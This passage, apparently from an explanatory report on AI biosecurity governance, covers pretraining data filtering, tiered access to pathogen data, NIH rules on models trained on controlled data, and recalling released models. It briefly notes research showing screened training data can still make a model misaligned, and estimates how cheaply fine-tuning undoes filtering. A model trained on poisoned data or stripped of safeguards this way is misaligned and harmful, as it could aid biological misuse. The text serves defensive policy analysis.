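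Filtering training data seems to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge, but not bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues describe studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small share of documents but can learn to be rude from almost any text.

### What filters miss and what they cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists cost, errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles. For example, LAION's filters let through more than 2,000 suspected links, while a keyword filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* removes many harmless biology papers. The benchmarks in *Deep Ignorance* showed no damage to the model, but they might not reveal that it had become worse at tasks such as helping a vaccine researcher.

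A filter can also fail because the harm isn't visible in any one document. Researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

The best evidence on how much data a developer has to remove comes from specialised biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights to learn patterns in protein sequences, much as a language model learns patterns in text. They trained some on the full dataset and others on versions with viral proteins removed, using filters of varying breadth.

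Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions of other proteins. The effect grew with model size because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got bigger. Maiwald and colleagues note that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion weights. This is encouraging because filtering would be of little use as a safeguard if its effect weakened as models grew.

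In models with 650 million weights, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the dataset) raised the average error on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the dataset) raised it by 0.161. The narrow filter therefore had about 63% of the effect while removing 1/42 as much data, which helps answer the objection that filtering takes too much from legitimate researchers. But in one of the largest models, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the lost performance, so a filter with a good average score may do little about a particular virus.

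### Putting the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. This restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of between $47 and $79 for the largest model and at most about 13 cents for the smallest ones. Training the largest model took roughly

6 operations × 3 billion weights × 315 billion tokens ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

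and undoing the filter took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or about 0.4% as much.

The cost of undoing the filter rises with model size. If it rose in proportion, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000, which many groups could afford. This estimate is rough because the cost grew faster than model size between some of the sizes tested, and each result comes from a single training run. The study measures how well models predict proteins, and nobody has a reliable way to translate that into the risk of a weapon.

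The *Deep Ignorance* models are not much more expensive to attack. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those 10,000-step fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 today. But an attacker would also need the right data, and the public dataset and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create. They think assembling good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require real expertise.

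If that is right, getting the data is a much bigger obstacle than the computing, and how well a filter holds up depends on how hard the data is to get. Protein sequences are mostly public, so the $79 is close to the full price for them. The price could stay much higher for data that nobody has published yet.

Maiwald and colleagues found some support for controlling data this way. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families and didn't generalise from the others to fill the gap. An attacker would therefore need data on the specific viruses they were interested in.

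### Tiered access to biological data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting new data according to what an AI model could learn from it. They define five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
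| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for viruses likely to infect humans |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural ones |

Level 0 would have no restrictions, and controls would get stricter at higher levels. These controls include signed logs of who used the data, limits on how much a person can download, hidden marks that identify the source of a leak, and decoy records that reveal an intruder. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where researchers send code to a secure computer that holds the data and staff check the results before anything leaves.

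This keeps the data in one place, where its owner can withdraw it, as do the APIs that CNIL prefers. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers to export the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, so the owner could withdraw the models too. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use such environments, but not for large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters.

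More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on this kind of data, but no government has adopted the five levels, so developers currently decide for themselves what to exclude. The teams behind two leading biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left many viral sequences out of the training data for the versions they published. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that without expert guidance on which data is risky, some developers are making their "best guess". She also said that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but that nobody should post it for anonymous download.

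The levels rest on an assumption that may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues expect data linking a virus's genes to its effects to be the most hazardous, because those effects are hard to predict from genes alone. But they acknowledge that several existing models predict how well a virus will thrive using only sequences. If models get good enough at this, restricting data at the higher levels will achieve less, and the sequences at level 1 are already widely available.

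Access rules also slow research that protects people. The proposal would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, since sharing data quickly can save many lives. The exception makes sense, but a government can't restore the restrictions after the outbreak if laboratories around the world have already downloaded the data.

### Controlling the model along with the data

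Restricting data achieves little if people can freely share a model trained on it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved researchers use human genetic data from its controlled collections under an agreement that covers both the data and anything derived from it. In 2025 it told them that the agreement also covers generative AI models trained on the data. Researchers may not share such a model outside the approved project or keep it after the project ends.

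The rule exists to protect the privacy of the people whose genomes are in the collections, but the same approach could work for pathogens. It controls a model because the researcher used controlled data, whereas the EDPB's test for anonymity depends on what someone could extract from the model. This avoids nearly all the difficulties of proving what a model has memorised, but it also restricts models that would reveal nothing.

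The rule is practical because NIH knows who has the data. Each user has applied for access and signed an agreement, and a university that ignores the terms risks losing access for its researchers. LAION had no such power over the people who used its links. The rule would be harder to apply to a student model trained only on the outputs of a controlled model, since the student's developer might never have signed an agreement.

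A government could also restrict models according to what they can do. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework that NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published in January 2026. Under this framework, access to a biological AI tool would depend on the risk it poses. That would cover a dangerous model trained entirely on public data, which a rule based on controlled data would miss. But somebody would have to test each tool, whereas applying the NIH rule only requires knowing where the training data came from.

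Developers could also build two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine hazardous knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can delete those weights before publishing the model and keep the complete version for trusted users. This is the same approach as the removable module, but organised by subject instead of by data owner.

### Where recall still helps

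A company that hosts its own model can still withdraw it, or restrict it to vetted users, if the training data turns out to include something hazardous. Copies that somebody stole or distilled beforehand would remain.

Such a company could go further and keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a separate database of sensitive research, which it could search only for trusted users. This would work because filtered models can still use information in the prompt, though that ability is a weakness when anyone can download the model. If a paper in the database proved too dangerous, the company could easily delete it.

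Recall is also worth attempting soon after a release, before many people have made copies. A laboratory that notices within an hour that it has posted the wrong file may be able to contact everyone who downloaded it, if its website keeps a log. Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, had been public for 14 months when Thiel published his report and for 22 months when Runway removed the model.

Even a late recall can influence the large majority of users, who mean no harm. Most people who trained on LAION-5B wanted a good image dataset, and Re-LAION-5B gives them one without the known links to abuse images. Removing a popular model from the main site where people look for it probably also stops some casual misuse, though a determined person will find another copy. Both benefits are worth having for abuse images, but they matter much less for pathogen data, where the determined person is the main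 concern.

LAION also now requires people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. If somebody finds more illegal links, it can contact the people who downloaded the dataset from LAION, but not anyone who got a copy from them.
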